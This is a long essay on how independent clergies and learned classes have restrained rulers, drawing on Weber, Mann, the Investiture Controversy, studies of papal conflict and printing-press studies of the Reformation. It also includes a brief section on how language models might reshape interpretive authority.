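# Independent clergies and intellectuals as checks on rulers, and what AI does to them

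## What makes a clergy or an intellectual class a check on rulers

In many societies, people other than the ruler have held the accepted right to say what scripture, law or the evidence requires. They include Catholic bishops in medieval Europe, Muslim scholars of religious law in the Middle East, Confucian-educated officials in China and, more recently, professors and scientists. Some of these groups used the right against kings, emperors and ruling parties. They declared a tax unlawful or refused to bless a war, and gave people who already disliked a government a reason to act together. Others spent most of their history telling subjects to obey. Historians and sociologists have long asked why these groups acted differently. The question has become practical again because many people now ask AI systems about religion, law, medicine and politics, and a small number of companies and governments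 build and run those systems.

### Interpretive authority, independence and checks

Suppose a king wants to tax salt, and custom in his country makes a new tax binding only if the chief judge finds it consistent with the old law. The judge has interpretive authority, which is the accepted right to say what a scripture, law, moral code or body of evidence means and requires. This right differs from the power to command. The judge has no soldiers, and the king can seize the salt whatever the judge finds.

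The judge's refusal does, however, make the tax more expensive to collect. Suppose the tax would bring in 10,000 silver coins. If the judge approves, most households pay, the collectors cost 1,000 and the king keeps 9,000. If the judge refuses, people hide their salt, the king has to send troops with the collectors at a cost of 7,000, and he keeps 3,000. If there is also a one-in-three chance of a rising that would cost 12,000 to put down, his expected loss from it is 4,000, so on average he ends up 1,000 worse off than if he had never tried. A check is a power to make a ruler's action less worthwhile or impossible. Checks come in degrees, and a judge who cannot stop the tax may still be one if his refusal makes the king consider a smaller tax.

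The same figures show a weakness in the arrangement. The judge's approval is worth up to 9,000 coins to the king, but the judge may be willing to sell it for much less. Winning a potential opponent's support with money, posts or privileges is called co-option, and it features prominently in the history of Muslim scholars in Egypt, Iraq and Iran. The king may not even have to pay if he appoints the judge and can dismiss him, because he can keep replacing judges until one approves. But if everyone knows the king could have had the approval just by asking, it will persuade fewer households to pay. Legitimation, meaning public endorsement that leads people to accept a ruler or policy as rightful, is worth most to a ruler when it comes from someone who could have refused.

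An independent stratum is a group that holds interpretive authority and does not owe its income, posts and following to the ruler. Being a group matters because a king can bribe, exile or kill one stubborn judge, and that ends the refusal unless other judges would have ruled the same way.

### Mann and Weber on religious and political power

*The Sources of Social Power*, by the sociologist Michael Mann, explains in general terms why the opinions of judges and priests matter. Mann defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they otherwise would not do, and he identifies four sources of it: ideological, economic, military and political. Each is partly autonomous of the others, so a group with little money and no army can still hold ideological power. Ideological power comes from the human need to find ultimate meaning in life, share norms and values, and take part in rituals with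 other people. No one can prove that a god exists or that a socialist future would work, so people rely on beliefs that make sense to them and also move them. Mann thinks people are most open to persuasion in a crisis, when the old beliefs and practices no longer seem to work and the alternatives are untested.

Ideological power often works in the ruler's favour, and how far it does so depends partly on which of Mann's three kinds of ideology is involved. Transcendent ideologies, such as a new religion, break through existing institutions, draw converts from many groups and build their own networks. Immanent ideologies strengthen the solidarity of an existing group. Institutionalised ideologies are values that people take for granted and that help to preserve the present order (patriarchy is his example), and they involve very little autonomous ideological power. A priest who preaches that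 kings are part of the natural order may therefore be no check on the king, even if his church is full every week.

Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, which works by command and conscious obedience, from diffused power, which spreads without anyone giving orders. Ideological power is more typically diffused. An interpreter can therefore change what many people do without being able to direct any of them, which becomes a problem once resistance needs a plan.

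Mann's account fits clergies better than universities. Ideologies in his sense consist of beliefs that science cannot test, whereas chemists and epidemiologists claim authority because other people can test their findings. Interpretive authority covers both cases, but a ruler would have to discredit a chemist in a different way from a bishop.

Max Weber had earlier defined the state and the church in parallel terms in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. He defined a state as an organisation whose staff successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force in enforcing its order, and a church as one whose staff claims the monopoly of legitimate "hierocratic coercion". This means enforcing rules by granting or denying religious benefits, as a priest does when he refuses a sinner the sacraments. Weber emphasised that control over these benefits, whether worldly or other-worldly,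 could become the basis of control over people.

*Hierocracia e inovação, dinâmica do conceito na Sociologia da Dominação* (Luciano Sathler, 2016) traces three arrangements of religious and secular power through Weber's later chapters on domination. In the first, priests rule, and one person is both king and highest priest. In the second, which Weber calls caesaropapism, a secular monarch holds supreme authority over religion in his own right. In the third, the ruler controls armed force but needs priests to legitimate him as the incarnation of a god or as a god's choice. Each side then has something the other wants, and they bargain and fight over the boundary between their powers. A clergy acts as a check mainly under this third arrangement, because a priest-king has no separate clergy to restrain him and a caesaropapist ruler's clergy works for him.

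Russia went a long way towards fully subordinating its church to the state. In 1721 Peter the Great replaced the church's head, the patriarch of Moscow, with a civil service department called the Most Holy Synod. Yet caesaropapism had limits. According to Sathler, Weber believed that secular rulers always ran some danger in confronting religious charisma. The Byzantine emperors controlled appointments to the patriarchate of Constantinople and presided over church councils, but several times they had to withdraw religious decrees because laypeople, monks and priests would not accept them.

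In Weber's account, the clergies best placed to bargain had a regular way of qualifying priests, a systematic doctrine and an administration of their own. They raised their own tax, the tithe, and secured land for the church through legal foundations. These strengths did not oblige them to oppose anyone. Clergies sometimes allied with small townspeople against feudal lords and kings who recognised no limits on their power, but in other places conquerors supported the local clergy because it helped to tame the people they had conquered. Weber also doubted that the strength of a nation's religious feeling could explain who won. Accidents of history mattered a good deal. In Japan, for example, the feudal lords never let a clergy grow strong.

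### How a stratum restrains a ruler

Gene Sharp argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers depend for their power on the cooperation of the population and its institutions. The sources of that power include the ruler's authority among the subjects, the number of people who obey and assist, and those people's skills and knowledge. The review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* adds material resources and sanctions from his longer list. It also explains his term "loci of power", which refers to the many groups and places in which power resides. These loci work against a ruler best when they are numerous and spread widely through society. A clergy or a university, as one such locus, seldom has much say over soldiers or the treasury, but it may control a large share of the authority and skills on which the ruler depends.

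Withholding legitimation is the simplest use of that control. In the sixteenth century Philip, the metropolitan (senior bishop) of Moscow, preached in front of Ivan the Terrible against the tsar's terror and refused him the customary blessing during the liturgy. Ivan called a church council, whose bishops deposed Philip on false charges. The tsar's men confined him to a monastery, where one of them is said to have smothered him after he refused another blessing. Philip's office gave his refusal weight, but Ivan overcame it easily because the other bishops obeyed him. Excommunication, the formal exclusion of a person from the church, is stronger because it also directs how other people act. Sathler notes that Weber compared it to a social and even economic boycott, since it marks out for the whole community whom to avoid.

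A clergy or intellectual class can also coordinate opposition. Most villages in the salt kingdom, for example, might refuse the tax if they expected the others to refuse too. Each village knows that the troops can easily crush one rebel village but would struggle to crush forty at once. Without news of the others, each pays. When the judge's ruling is read aloud in every market on the same morning, each village learns that the tax is unlawful and that all the other villages have just heard the same thing. The villages may then refuse to pay even if their opinion of the king hasn't changed. Weekly sermons, pilgrimages and lectures can also coordinate people in this way, so a ruler who understands this will worry about the gatherings as much as about what is said at them.

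The ability of a clergy or intellectual class to shelter dissenters depends more on its property and jurisdiction than on its doctrine. A monastery with its own land can feed a man whom the king has dismissed. A religious court with the right to try its own members can keep him out of the king's court, and a university that chooses its own teachers can give him a post and students. These institutions can protect him even if their members disagree with him entirely. Shelter also reduces the penalty for people who have not yet spoken, because they would have somewhere to go afterwards.

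Finally, members of a clergy or an intellectual class can refuse to do skilled work. Governments need people to keep records, draft laws, judge cases and teach, and for long periods most of the people who could do this were clergy or scholars. The harm a refusal would do depends on how fast the ruler can replace them. Weber, in Sathler's summary, described how political rulers drew ascetic monks into their own administrations. Monks in these posts could withhold work the ruler needed, but they risked losing their posts if they did.

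### Four questions to ask of any clergy or learned class

Whether a particular group could restrain a particular ruler depends in large part on the answers to four questions.

1. Who pays the interpreters? Income from tithes, endowed land, fees or believers' gifts leaves them freer than a salary from the treasury, though donors can have demands of their own.
2. Who appoints them? Weber had a pair of terms for this. A group is autonomous if its members set its rules, and autocephalous if its head acts by the group's own authority and does not answer to outsiders. The two can come apart: Alsace-Lorraine under the German Empire had a limited autonomy, while the Kaiser chose its governor. A group that has neither is for Weber usually just a part of the larger body, like a regiment in an army.
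3. Who follows them? An interpreter whom nobody heeds has nothing to sell and nothing to threaten with.
4. What can they withhold? It may be a blessing, a legal ruling, a degree or a day's work, and it matters how easily the ruler can get the same thing elsewhere.

The answers need not agree. The chief judge might live on his family's estates, owe his post to the king and have a following only in the capital. The king could then easily dismiss him but not cut off his income, and the judge would be of little use to the villages. The answers also change over time, often without anyone intending it. A ruler who founds schools for administrators may only want better records, but within a generation he no longer needs the monks to keep them.

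### Language models and four views of their effect

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which produce text; a chatbot is a product built on one. The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and the choice of writing affects what the model will treat as normal or true. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding some answers over others, using people's ratings or written principles. This shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to discuss and how it handles disputed subjects. The developer, or another company that builds a product on the model, then adds standing instructions that users generally do not see, such as to avoid recommending a political party. Separate filters may block certain questions or answers. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change all this at any time,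 for every user at once. It gives up much of that control if it releases an open-weight model, which lets people download the weights, or parameters, the numbers that training has fixed. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission, drop the instructions and filters, and train it further towards different answers. The copy still reflects its original training, and running a large model takes expensive hardware, so a university or a government has more of this freedom than a single believer with a laptop.

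People who think about what such systems will do to interpretive authority hold four main views.

- AI removes the stratum. People stop taking their questions to clergy and scholars, and rulers stop needing their skilled work, so these groups lose both their following and anything worth withholding.
- AI spreads the stratum's authority to everyone. A person who can examine a scripture, a statute or a medical study with a chatbot's help has less need to defer to a professional, and a ruler then faces a whole public of capable interpreters, which is harder to buy than a clergy.
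- AI gathers authority around expert consensus. A few models, trained on much the same writing and steered towards mainstream sources, give similar answers to millions of people and draw opinion towards what most specialists already think. Established scholarship gains influence in this way, and dissenting schools may lose it.
- The old strata were seldom independent or benign, so less is at stake. Many clergies and learned classes lived on rulers' money, justified what rulers did and persecuted dissenters of their own, and a society that lost them would lose a check that had rarely worked.

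## The medieval papacy against emperors and kings

In the early eleventh century most bishops in western Europe owed their posts to a king or a local lord. Kings wanted to choose bishops because bishops held large estates and ran much of the royal administration. Since a bishop could not leave his office to a son, every death gave the king the appointment again. The king appointed a bishop by investiture, a ceremony in which he handed him a ring and a staff. These stood for the bishop's marriage to his church and his care for its people, so a layman appeared to be conferring a spiritual office. The German kings, who by custom became Holy Roman emperors, had also named several popes.

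In 494 Pope Gelasius I told the emperor Anastasius that two powers ruled the world, the authority of priests and the power of kings. He wrote that the priests' authority carried more weight because they would have to answer to God even for kings, but he accepted that priests should obey the emperor's laws on public order. His letter is the first text in McGill University's *Documents of the Investiture Controversy*, a collection of translations, and Gregory VII would probably have agreed with most of it. Yet for more than five centuries, popes who held Gelasius's doctrine lacked the power to stop kings from choosing bishops.

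The popes first had to get control of their own office. In 1056 Emperor Henry III died and left a five-year-old heir, Henry IV. Three years later Pope Nicholas II and a council in Rome decreed that the cardinal bishops would lead the election of future popes, and that they could meet outside Rome if they could not hold a free election there. The young king kept only a vague right to "honour and reverence". The wording was disputed, and another version of the decree survives in which the king leads the election together with the clergy.

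### From the claims of 1075 to the exile of Gregory VII

Gregory VII became pope in 1073. His register for 1075 contains the *Dictatus papae*, a list of 27 claims about papal power, including that the pope may depose emperors, that he may free subjects from their oaths to wicked men, and that no one may judge him. Some scholars think that the list is later and that Gregory did not write it, but it fits what he did. He also banned lay investiture. The text of his first ban is lost. When he repeated it in 1078, he threatened any cleric who accepted a church from a layman, and in 1080 he also threatened the laymen who gave them, including emperors. A German king who obeyed would have lost control of much of his own government.

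The quarrel came to a head over Milan, where Henry and the church reformers backed rival archbishops. In January 1076 Henry assembled his bishops at Worms. UC Davis' *Renunciation of Gregory VII by the German Bishops* begins with the names of 26 archbishops and bishops who addressed the pope as "Brother Hildebrand", his name before his election, and accused him of usurping his office. Henry's own letter called him a false monk and told him to come down from the papal throne. Ivan the Terrible later removed Philip of Moscow in much the same way, but Ivan had Philip within reach, while Henry was across the Alps from Gregory.

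Gregory replied on 22 February. In a prayer to St Peter, he took the government of Germany and Italy from Henry, released all Christians from their oaths to him, forbade anyone to serve him as king and excommunicated him. The release from oaths was probably the most dangerous part. Saxon nobles had recently fought a war against Henry, and other princes distrusted him, but a sworn vassal who rebelled was a traitor. Now the pope had told them all that their oaths no longer bound them. That autumn the princes resolved to abandon Henry unless he obtained absolution within a year of the sentence, and they invited Gregory to Augsburg to judge the case.

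Gregory understood that the penalty worked only if he alone could lift it. In a letter of August 1076, summarized by the University of Tübingen, he forbade anyone to absolve the king without consulting him. If Henry could have obtained absolution from a friendly archbishop, the princes' deadline would have put little pressure on him.

Henry therefore crossed the Alps to see the pope, taking his wife and infant son through an exceptionally cold winter. In January 1077 he reached Canossa, the castle of Gregory's ally Matilda of Tuscany. Contemporaries reported that he waited at the gate for three days as a penitent. Gregory absolved him. The nineteenth-century church historian Philip Schaff, in *Canossa. 1077*, took the scene to mean the subjection of the state to the Church, but the outcome for each man makes that look less clear. Gregory could hardly turn away a repentant sinner without discrediting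 the sacrament on which his power rested, and by absolving Henry he gave up the penalty that Henry had feared. Henry had met the deadline and no longer had to face his enemies at Augsburg with the pope as judge.

Gregory VII tried to leave the question of Henry's kingship open. He told the German princes that nothing definite was yet decided, according to the summary of *Registrum IV, 12* in the Gregory 7th Letter Database. Three years later, in *Second Banning and Dethronement of Henry IV*, he insisted that at Canossa he had restored Henry to communion but had not given him back the kingdom. Soldiers and tax collectors were unlikely to observe so fine a distinction. Gregory also could not control the princes, who elected Duke Rudolf of Swabia king in March 1077 without, by his own account, asking his advice. For three years he declined to choose between the two kings and offered to hear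 both sides. By October 1079 he had to defend himself to his German supporters against the charge of being too passive, according to the same database's summary of *Registrum VII, 3*.

On 7 March 1080 Gregory finally chose between Henry and Rudolf. He excommunicated and deposed Henry again, granted Germany to Rudolf and prayed that Henry would win no battle for the rest of his life. The sentence was much like the first, but this time it failed. Most of Henry's princes stayed loyal. In June a council of Henry's bishops elected a rival pope, and in October Rudolf died of wounds from a battle. Henry could now get from the rival pope what Gregory was withholding. In 1084, after Henry had taken most of Rome, the rival pope crowned him emperor there. The Normans of southern Italy rescued Gregory and sacked the city, and he left with them. He died in Salerno in 1085.

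Canossa makes excommunication look stronger than it usually was. In a draft of *Tilly Goes to Church*, the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse (2022) counted 47 occasions between 1050 and 1303 on which popes excommunicated rulers for political reasons, such as disobeying a papal order or refusing to go on crusade. Henry IV was excommunicated most often, five times by three popes. She found that the penalty weakly shortened reigns, mainly in a ruler's first fifteen years. Excommunicated rulers who survived that long tended to outlast rulers who had not been excommunicated. This may partly be an artefact, since a king who reigned for forty years had more time to anger a pope. But the general finding agrees with the events of 1080: excommunication worked when a ruler already had enemies strong enough to use it.

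### The Concordat of Worms

The quarrel over investiture continued after both men had died. In 1111 Pope Paschal II proposed to Henry IV's son, Henry V, that the bishops give back the lands and offices they held from the crown and that the king stop investing them. When Paschal had the terms read out in St Peter's, the bishops protested so fiercely that the ceremony collapsed. Henry took the pope prisoner and made him concede the right of investiture instead, but a church council rejected that concession too the following year. The medieval Church was a centralised clergy, meaning one with a head who can bargain for all its members, but twice in a row its head had agreed to terms that the members would not accept. Their resistance made it hard for a pope to bargain away the bishops' interests, though it also delayed peace.

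Henry V and Pope Calixtus II settled their dispute in 1122 with the Concordat of Worms. The emperor gave up investiture with ring and staff and promised free election and consecration of bishops throughout his lands. Calixtus allowed him to attend elections in Germany and, where the electors disagreed, to support the candidate with the better claim after consulting the other bishops of the province. The winner then received the lands and governing rights of the bishopric from the emperor, who touched him with a lance. In Burgundy and Italy, the new bishop took office first, and the emperor had to hand over the property within six months.

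The emperor had lost the symbols of spiritual authority but kept a good deal of influence over who became a German bishop. In *From Investiture to Worms*, Bueno de Mesquita and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) examined this settlement together with similar ones that the kings of England and France had reached in 1107. They found that the agreements increased lay rulers' influence over the choice of bishops in wealthy dioceses relative to poor ones. Kings most wanted to fill the wealthy dioceses with their own people.

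### Land, law and clerks

The Church was still in a better position than most clergies in history, partly because of who paid it. Besides the tithes and endowed lands that Weber emphasised, popes received income from kings. A king could surrender his kingdom to the pope and receive it back as a fief, in return for yearly tribute or military service, and anyone who then attacked him was also injuring the Church. Hungary, Poland, Bohemia, Scandinavia and the British Isles were all held this way at various times. The bishops' wealth was less clearly an advantage. Much of it had come from kings, and the uproar of 1111 showed that the bishops had little desire to be free of royal interference if it meant losing their estates.

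After 1059 the cardinals chose the pope, and he lived outside the German kingdom, so an emperor had to bring an army over the Alps to remove him. Henry IV did this, but it took him four years from the second deposition. The bishops were closer and much easier to pressure, as their signatures at Worms show. The pope also had a large following, since almost everyone in western Europe had been baptised into the Church and no king claimed he could forgive sins or promise eternal life.

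Popes could also withhold legal services and literate staff. Grzymala-Busse explained in *Anna Grzymala-Busse on the Sacred Foundations of Modern Politics*, an interview for the podcast Democracy Paradox, that church courts offered fairly cheap and easy justice, so people brought them contract disputes as well as church business. In the contest with Henry, both sides searched old law for arguments, and the popes at first had the advantage because they had kept the archives and trained the clerks. Kings and emperors caught up by supporting law schools, paying professors and in time filling their offices with laymen. Kings then had their own lawyers to answer the pope, who could no longer embarrass them so easily by out-arguing them.

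### Counting the popes' wars

Grzymala-Busse has tried to measure how the popes' conflicts affected European states. In *Tilly Goes to Church* (2023), she argued that Germany and Italy stayed divided for centuries largely because medieval popes had fought the emperors who might have united them. The usual account, associated with the sociologist Charles Tilly, is that wars between rulers after about 1500 eliminated weak states and produced fewer, larger ones.

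She divided western Christian Europe into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres and followed them from 1000 to 1800. To measure fragmentation, she counted the state borders crossing each square, so a square wholly inside one state scored zero. To measure papal conflict, she counted four kinds of event over a rolling five-year period: wars that rulers fought on a pope's behalf, papal depositions of rulers, crusades against particular rulers, and attacks that popes led or paid for. She weighted them equally, and one incident could count more than once. For example, a proxy war to depose a ruler who had invaded the pope's own territory would score three. For wars among secular rulers she used an existing dataset. Her regressions compare each square with itself at other times, so mountains and coastlines cannot explain the results. They also remove whatever changed everywhere in the same year.

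Between 1000 and 1350, each additional papal conflict was associated with 0.139 more borders in a square. The estimate rose to 0.184 when she controlled for parliaments and cities, and to 0.213 when she added self-governing towns and inheritance by the eldest son. These estimates amount to roughly one extra border for every five to seven conflicts. The estimates for secular war in the same period are all close to zero. After 1450, papal conflict is again associated with fragmentation, but it overlaps so closely with the wars of the Reformation that she could not separate the two.

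The association was strongest inside the Holy Roman Empire, and elsewhere popes often helped rulers consolidate power. They helped Polish kings who joined them against the Empire to build up their government, and even let them name their own bishops. A Polish bishop therefore had less protection from his king than a German bishop did, because the pope had no quarrel with Poland. Popes mostly left English kings alone. In a decretal of 1202, Innocent III endorsed the principle that every king is an emperor in his own kingdom. He aimed it at the German emperor, but kings soon noticed that it also freed them from obeying the pope.

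### Doubts about the cause

Grzymala-Busse develops the argument in *Sacred Foundations*, which reviewers mostly praised, though they questioned this part. Dufouleur (2023), in *The ecclesiastic roots of the modern state*, doubted that anyone can define and count conflicts and borders consistently over so many centuries from patchy records. He also thought it a stretch to turn a correlation into a systematic cause. Doucette (2024) pointed out that the papal and secular conflicts come from different datasets. The papal count includes depositions, for instance, so the comparison may reflect the kind of event more than who was fighting. He also wanted to see how fragmentation changed before and after each conflict.

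Causation might also run the other way, with popes picking fights where authority was already weak. Grzymala-Busse replied that popes targeted the strongest ruler in Europe and spared the weaker ones at its edges, and that the Empire broke up after the popes' efforts began in earnest in the late twelfth century. This makes reverse causation unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a third explanation. German emperors who spent years trying to rule Italy would have both clashed with the pope and neglected Germany, so the princes at home might have gained as much power even if every pope had stayed neutral.

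The medieval historian Brett Whalen (2024), in his review of *Sacred Foundations*, disputed that the popes had a lasting policy of breaking up the Empire. Innocent III worked to secure the throne for Otto of Brunswick before he turned against him, and after Innocent IV deposed Frederick II in 1245, popes looked for a suitable new emperor. Whalen thinks they wanted an emperor who would respect the clergy's rights and the pope's territory in Italy. If he is right, the popes look more like a check in the ordinary sense, since they were trying to restrain emperors, and the Empire's collapse was a side effect that they sometimes tried to prevent. Grzymala-Busse's own claims are also more modest than the debate suggests. Saylor (2023), in another review of the book, quotes her as denying that the Church determined how European states developed.

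### Armies and heretics

A harder objection is that the popes restrained emperors with other people's soldiers, and so were just one more power in the wars of the time. Their own armies were weak. The Normans captured Leo IX in 1053, and Roger of Sicily captured Innocent II in 1139 and made him give up his claim to Sicily and Apulia. Popes did better when they hired or persuaded others to fight for them. According to Grzymala-Busse, Innocent IV sold Henry III of England the right to invade Sicily for 90,000 pounds. When Henry could not pay, the papacy gave Sicily to Charles of Anjou, whose victory in 1268 ended Frederick II's dynasty. Such allies could also do harm, as in 1084, when the Normans who came to help Gregory VII sacked Rome.

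But the allies wanted what only a pope could give. He could recognise a conquest as lawful, offer a crown, or promise men who fought a German emperor the same spiritual rewards as men who fought for Jerusalem. Charles of Anjou had an army before the pope blessed his invasion, but the blessing made it a crusade. The pope was using his interpretive authority to support a war.

The Church also used force against people far weaker than emperors. In 1209 Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars of southern France, Christians who had their own clergy and rejected Rome's sacraments. In 1233 and 1234 crusaders with papal blessing fought the Stedinger, peasants in northern Germany who refused to pay the tithe. Kings persecuted heretics too, and a Church under royal control might have been no gentler; the Byzantine and Russian cases don't suggest otherwise. But the persecution can't be separated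 from the Church's check on kings, which relied on the fear of excommunication. People feared it because they believed there was no salvation outside the Church, and a village that got its rites from a Cathar preacher had no reason to. The popes defended their monopoly on salvation against dissenters for much the same reason that they defended it against Henry's rival pope, and according to the *Dictatus* nobody on earth could judge them for how they did it.

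### Ideas or rivalry

Gregory's two sentences against Henry are fairly close to an experiment. He made the same claims against the same king in 1076 and 1080, but the results were opposite because the princes behaved differently. Longer comparisons also suggest that doctrine alone did little to restrain rulers. Gelasius had stated the doctrine in 494, but it restrained few kings until the popes had an elected office and allies of their own. Eastern Christians shared the scriptures and the early councils with Rome, but their church had no head beyond the Byzantine emperor's reach, and its resistance to him achieved little more than the occasional withdrawal of a decree. Grzymala-Busse thinks the popes were motivated by the Church's autonomy rather than by doctrine.

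Rivalry only partly explains Canossa. German dukes had rebelled against their kings before, and kings had usually answered with armies or grants of land. In 1076 the princes made their obedience depend on absolution, and Henry stopped the revolt for a few weeks by kneeling to the pope. Neither side would have done this if people had thought excommunication was only words. The most reasonable conclusion is that shared beliefs gave the pope something that rulers and rebels both wanted, but that it restrained a king only when another armed power had a use for it.

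The popes lost that position before they lost the beliefs that supported it. Boniface VIII excommunicated kings for political reasons seven times, more than any other pope, and in 1303 agents of the French king seized him at Anagni. His successors soon moved to Avignon, where they supported the French monarchy. The Empire remained divided, and after 1517 this hurt Rome because the Elector of Saxony was strong enough in his own lands to protect Martin Luther from both the pope and the emperor.

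## Printing and the Reformation: who gained when interpretation spread

Luther, a friar who taught theology at Wittenberg, circulated his Ninety-five Theses in October 1517. They attacked the sale of indulgences, which the Church offered as a way to shorten a soul's punishment after death. Printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published editions, while the Elector of Saxony's protection kept Luther alive. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) reports that Luther wrote 30 publications between 1517 and 1520, which together sold more than 300,000 copies. By 1600 much of northern Europe had left the Catholic Church. The Reformation is the best-documented case of a technology widening access to an authoritative text, and in most places princes gained more power from it than the new readers did.

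### How print weakened Rome's hold on scripture

Johannes Gutenberg built his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press, and printers had produced nearly eight million books. Together with cheaper paper and better ink, the press cut the price of a book by around 85 per cent. The Church was one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered service books, papal decrees and the indulgences that Luther later attacked, so the technology itself gave him no particular advantage.

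Pamphlets suited dissenters better than they suited Rome. A typical one ran to eight pages, cost little and was easy to hide. Most people could not read, but pedlars called out the titles and a literate bystander could read out the rest. Because transport was expensive and copyright did not exist, pamphlets usually spread by being reprinted. A printer in the next city needed only one copy to make hundreds more, and a bishop who wanted to stop a pamphlet had to find every printer. A small group of literate priests and scholars then usually won the city over. Many of them already held church posts and could preach the new ideas from their own pulpits, so a large part of the revolt against the clergy came from within the clergy.

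Printers had already published 18 editions of the German Bible before Luther's New Testament of 1522, but the translators had worked from the Latin text that the Church used. In that text Jesus tells people to "do penance", which priests took to support the sacrament of confessing to a priest and carrying out the penalty he sets. The Greek word means something closer to a change of mind. In his first two theses, Luther argued that Jesus wanted lifelong repentance and could not have meant the sacrament. If Luther was right, believers needed priests much less and did not need indulgences. William Tyndale's English New Testament of 1526 used "repent" instead of "do penance", "congregation" instead of "church" and "senior" instead of "priest". Thomas More, later Henry VIII's lord chancellor, attacked these choices at length, because people who read that Christ would build his "congregation" on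 a rock might not connect the verse with the pope.

### Rubin's test of the printing press

Historians have long argued about how much the press mattered. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who wrote a classic history of the printed book, called the idea that the press had produced the Reformation a "ridiculous thesis". The Hussites of Bohemia had broken with Rome a century before Luther without any presses.

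Rubin tested the idea on cities in central and western Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. Without controls, cities with presses were less likely to turn Protestant. But printers had settled in large cities and near the bishops and universities that bought books, and cities with a bishop tended to stay Catholic. Rubin controlled for these factors and for trade links, self-government and the distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform. With these controls, cities with presses were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. He found no reliable difference for 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

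These controls could not account for unrecorded differences between cities, such as how many people could read before 1450. Rubin therefore used each city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's assistants and partners, who kept the alloy for casting metal type secret, so presses spread outward from Mainz in rough circles. If being near Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more likely, the differences in presses that distance explains can be used to estimate the effect of printing. Rubin checked that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a city governed itself, had a bishop or had grown quickly in the fifteenth century. By this method, having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 43.6 points in 1560 and 28.7 points in 1600. The published article, *Printing and Protestants* (2014), gives an effect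 of at least 29 points by 1600.

The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. The estimate for 1560 is more than four times the one from the ordinary comparison. Rubin argues that the ordinary comparison hides the effect of printing because a strong Church presence attracted presses and also held back Protestantism. That is plausible, but some small towns are in his sample only because they had a press, while similar towns without one are missing. He acknowledges that distance from Mainz is a weaker predictor when he leaves those towns out. Another statistical method also gave weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was negative and indistinguishable from zero. Early presses probably helped the Reformation to start. By 1600 presses were more common, and rulers had more influence over which cities stayed Protestant.

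### What princes paid for legitimation

Preachers and pamphlets could persuade a congregation, but in most places a prince or a city council decided whether the old Church would keep its property. In *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018) explain what followed by a change in what rulers had to give up for religious legitimacy. Before 1517 only the Catholic Church could provide it in western Europe, and in return rulers gave the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of political power. In the salt kingdom, the only chief judge could ask almost 9,000 coins to approve the tax. If a second judge with an equal following offers to approve it for 1,000, the first can't ask for much more than that.

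Protestants also made Catholic approval less valuable to princes by rejecting Rome's teaching and drawing away some of the people who had cared about that approval. Rome had trouble matching what Protestants offered princes because some of it conflicted with Catholic doctrine. It could hardly tell princes to close the monasteries while teaching that monks' prayers helped to save souls.

The Protestant theologians wanted monastic wealth to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief, with rulers keeping only what was left. But they needed the princes to protect them from the emperor. Theologians advising the Schmalkaldic League, the Protestant princes' military alliance, drafted an agreement that reserved the land for church uses. The rulers of Pomerania and Württemberg rejected it, and the League never adopted it. In Hesse, 40 per cent of monastic wealth went to the ruler, and by 1565 monastery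 lands brought him 25,000 guilders a year, a seventh of the state's revenue. The count of East Frisia turned one monastery into a summer house for himself and another into a residence for his brother. Some of the money went to orphans, the poor and former monks, but Cantoni and colleagues found that rulers had enriched themselves significantly in 16 of 18 Protestant territories.

By 1600, the average number of monasteries within 25 kilometres of a German town had fallen by more than two-thirds where the ruler turned Protestant, and by much less where he stayed Catholic.

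University graduates also moved away from Church careers, so Protestant princes could hire men who would once have become canons. Before the Reformation, about 57 per cent of graduates took their first job in the Church. After 1520 that share fell by about 12 points more at universities that turned Protestant than at those that stayed Catholic. Theology dropped from around 10 per cent of degrees to under 2 per cent at Protestant universities, while at Catholic universities it fell for a time but had recovered by 1600. Graduates of Protestant universities also seem to have taken more administrative jobs. The rise was about five points from a base of 10 per cent, but it falls just short of statistical significance, and careers are known for only about a quarter of students.

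Construction shifted along with the money. By the end of the century, Protestant towns were starting nearly twice as many secular buildings as churches, while Catholic towns started about equal numbers. After 1550, Protestant territories began roughly 1.5 more secular buildings per decade than the comparison with Catholic territories would predict, a large difference given the pre-Reformation average of 2.2. About half of the extra buildings were palaces and administrative offices. Schools, hospitals and barracks do not explain the increase. The relative fall in church building is less certain, because it loses statistical significance when Cantoni and colleagues account for how much each territory had built before.

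The duchy of Saxony is good evidence that Protestantism caused change in the territories that adopted it, rather than being chosen by territories that were already changing. Duke Georg, a firm Catholic, had outlived his sons and was trying to leave the duchy to a Catholic Habsburg instead of his Protestant brother. He died in 1539 before he could complete the arrangements. His death, which had nothing to do with the local economy, brought his brother to power, and monastery closures sharply accelerated.

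Catholic regions provide some support for the idea of competition. After 1550, the increase in secular building was about 1.2 buildings per decade larger in Protestant territories than in Catholic areas far from a Protestant border, but only about 0.1 larger than in Catholic areas next to one. A Catholic ruler with Protestant neighbours could more credibly threaten to change sides. Still, nobody wrote down what rulers had to concede for legitimation, and the accounts would look much the same if a prince had taken a monastery merely because no one could stop him. The League's rejected draft is better evidence that the two sides bargained, because it records what the theologians asked for before they settled for less.

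### Henry VIII and the English Church

In England the king moved to leave Rome before most of his subjects wanted to. Henry VIII had written a book against Luther, but the pope would not annul his marriage to Catherine of Aragon. Henry responded by removing the English clergy's independence in stages. He first accused the clergy of breaking the law by operating church courts. In 1531, according to Thomas More Studies (2021), they paid £100,000 for a pardon, and their assembly, Convocation, accepted him as head of the Church as far as the law of Christ allowed.

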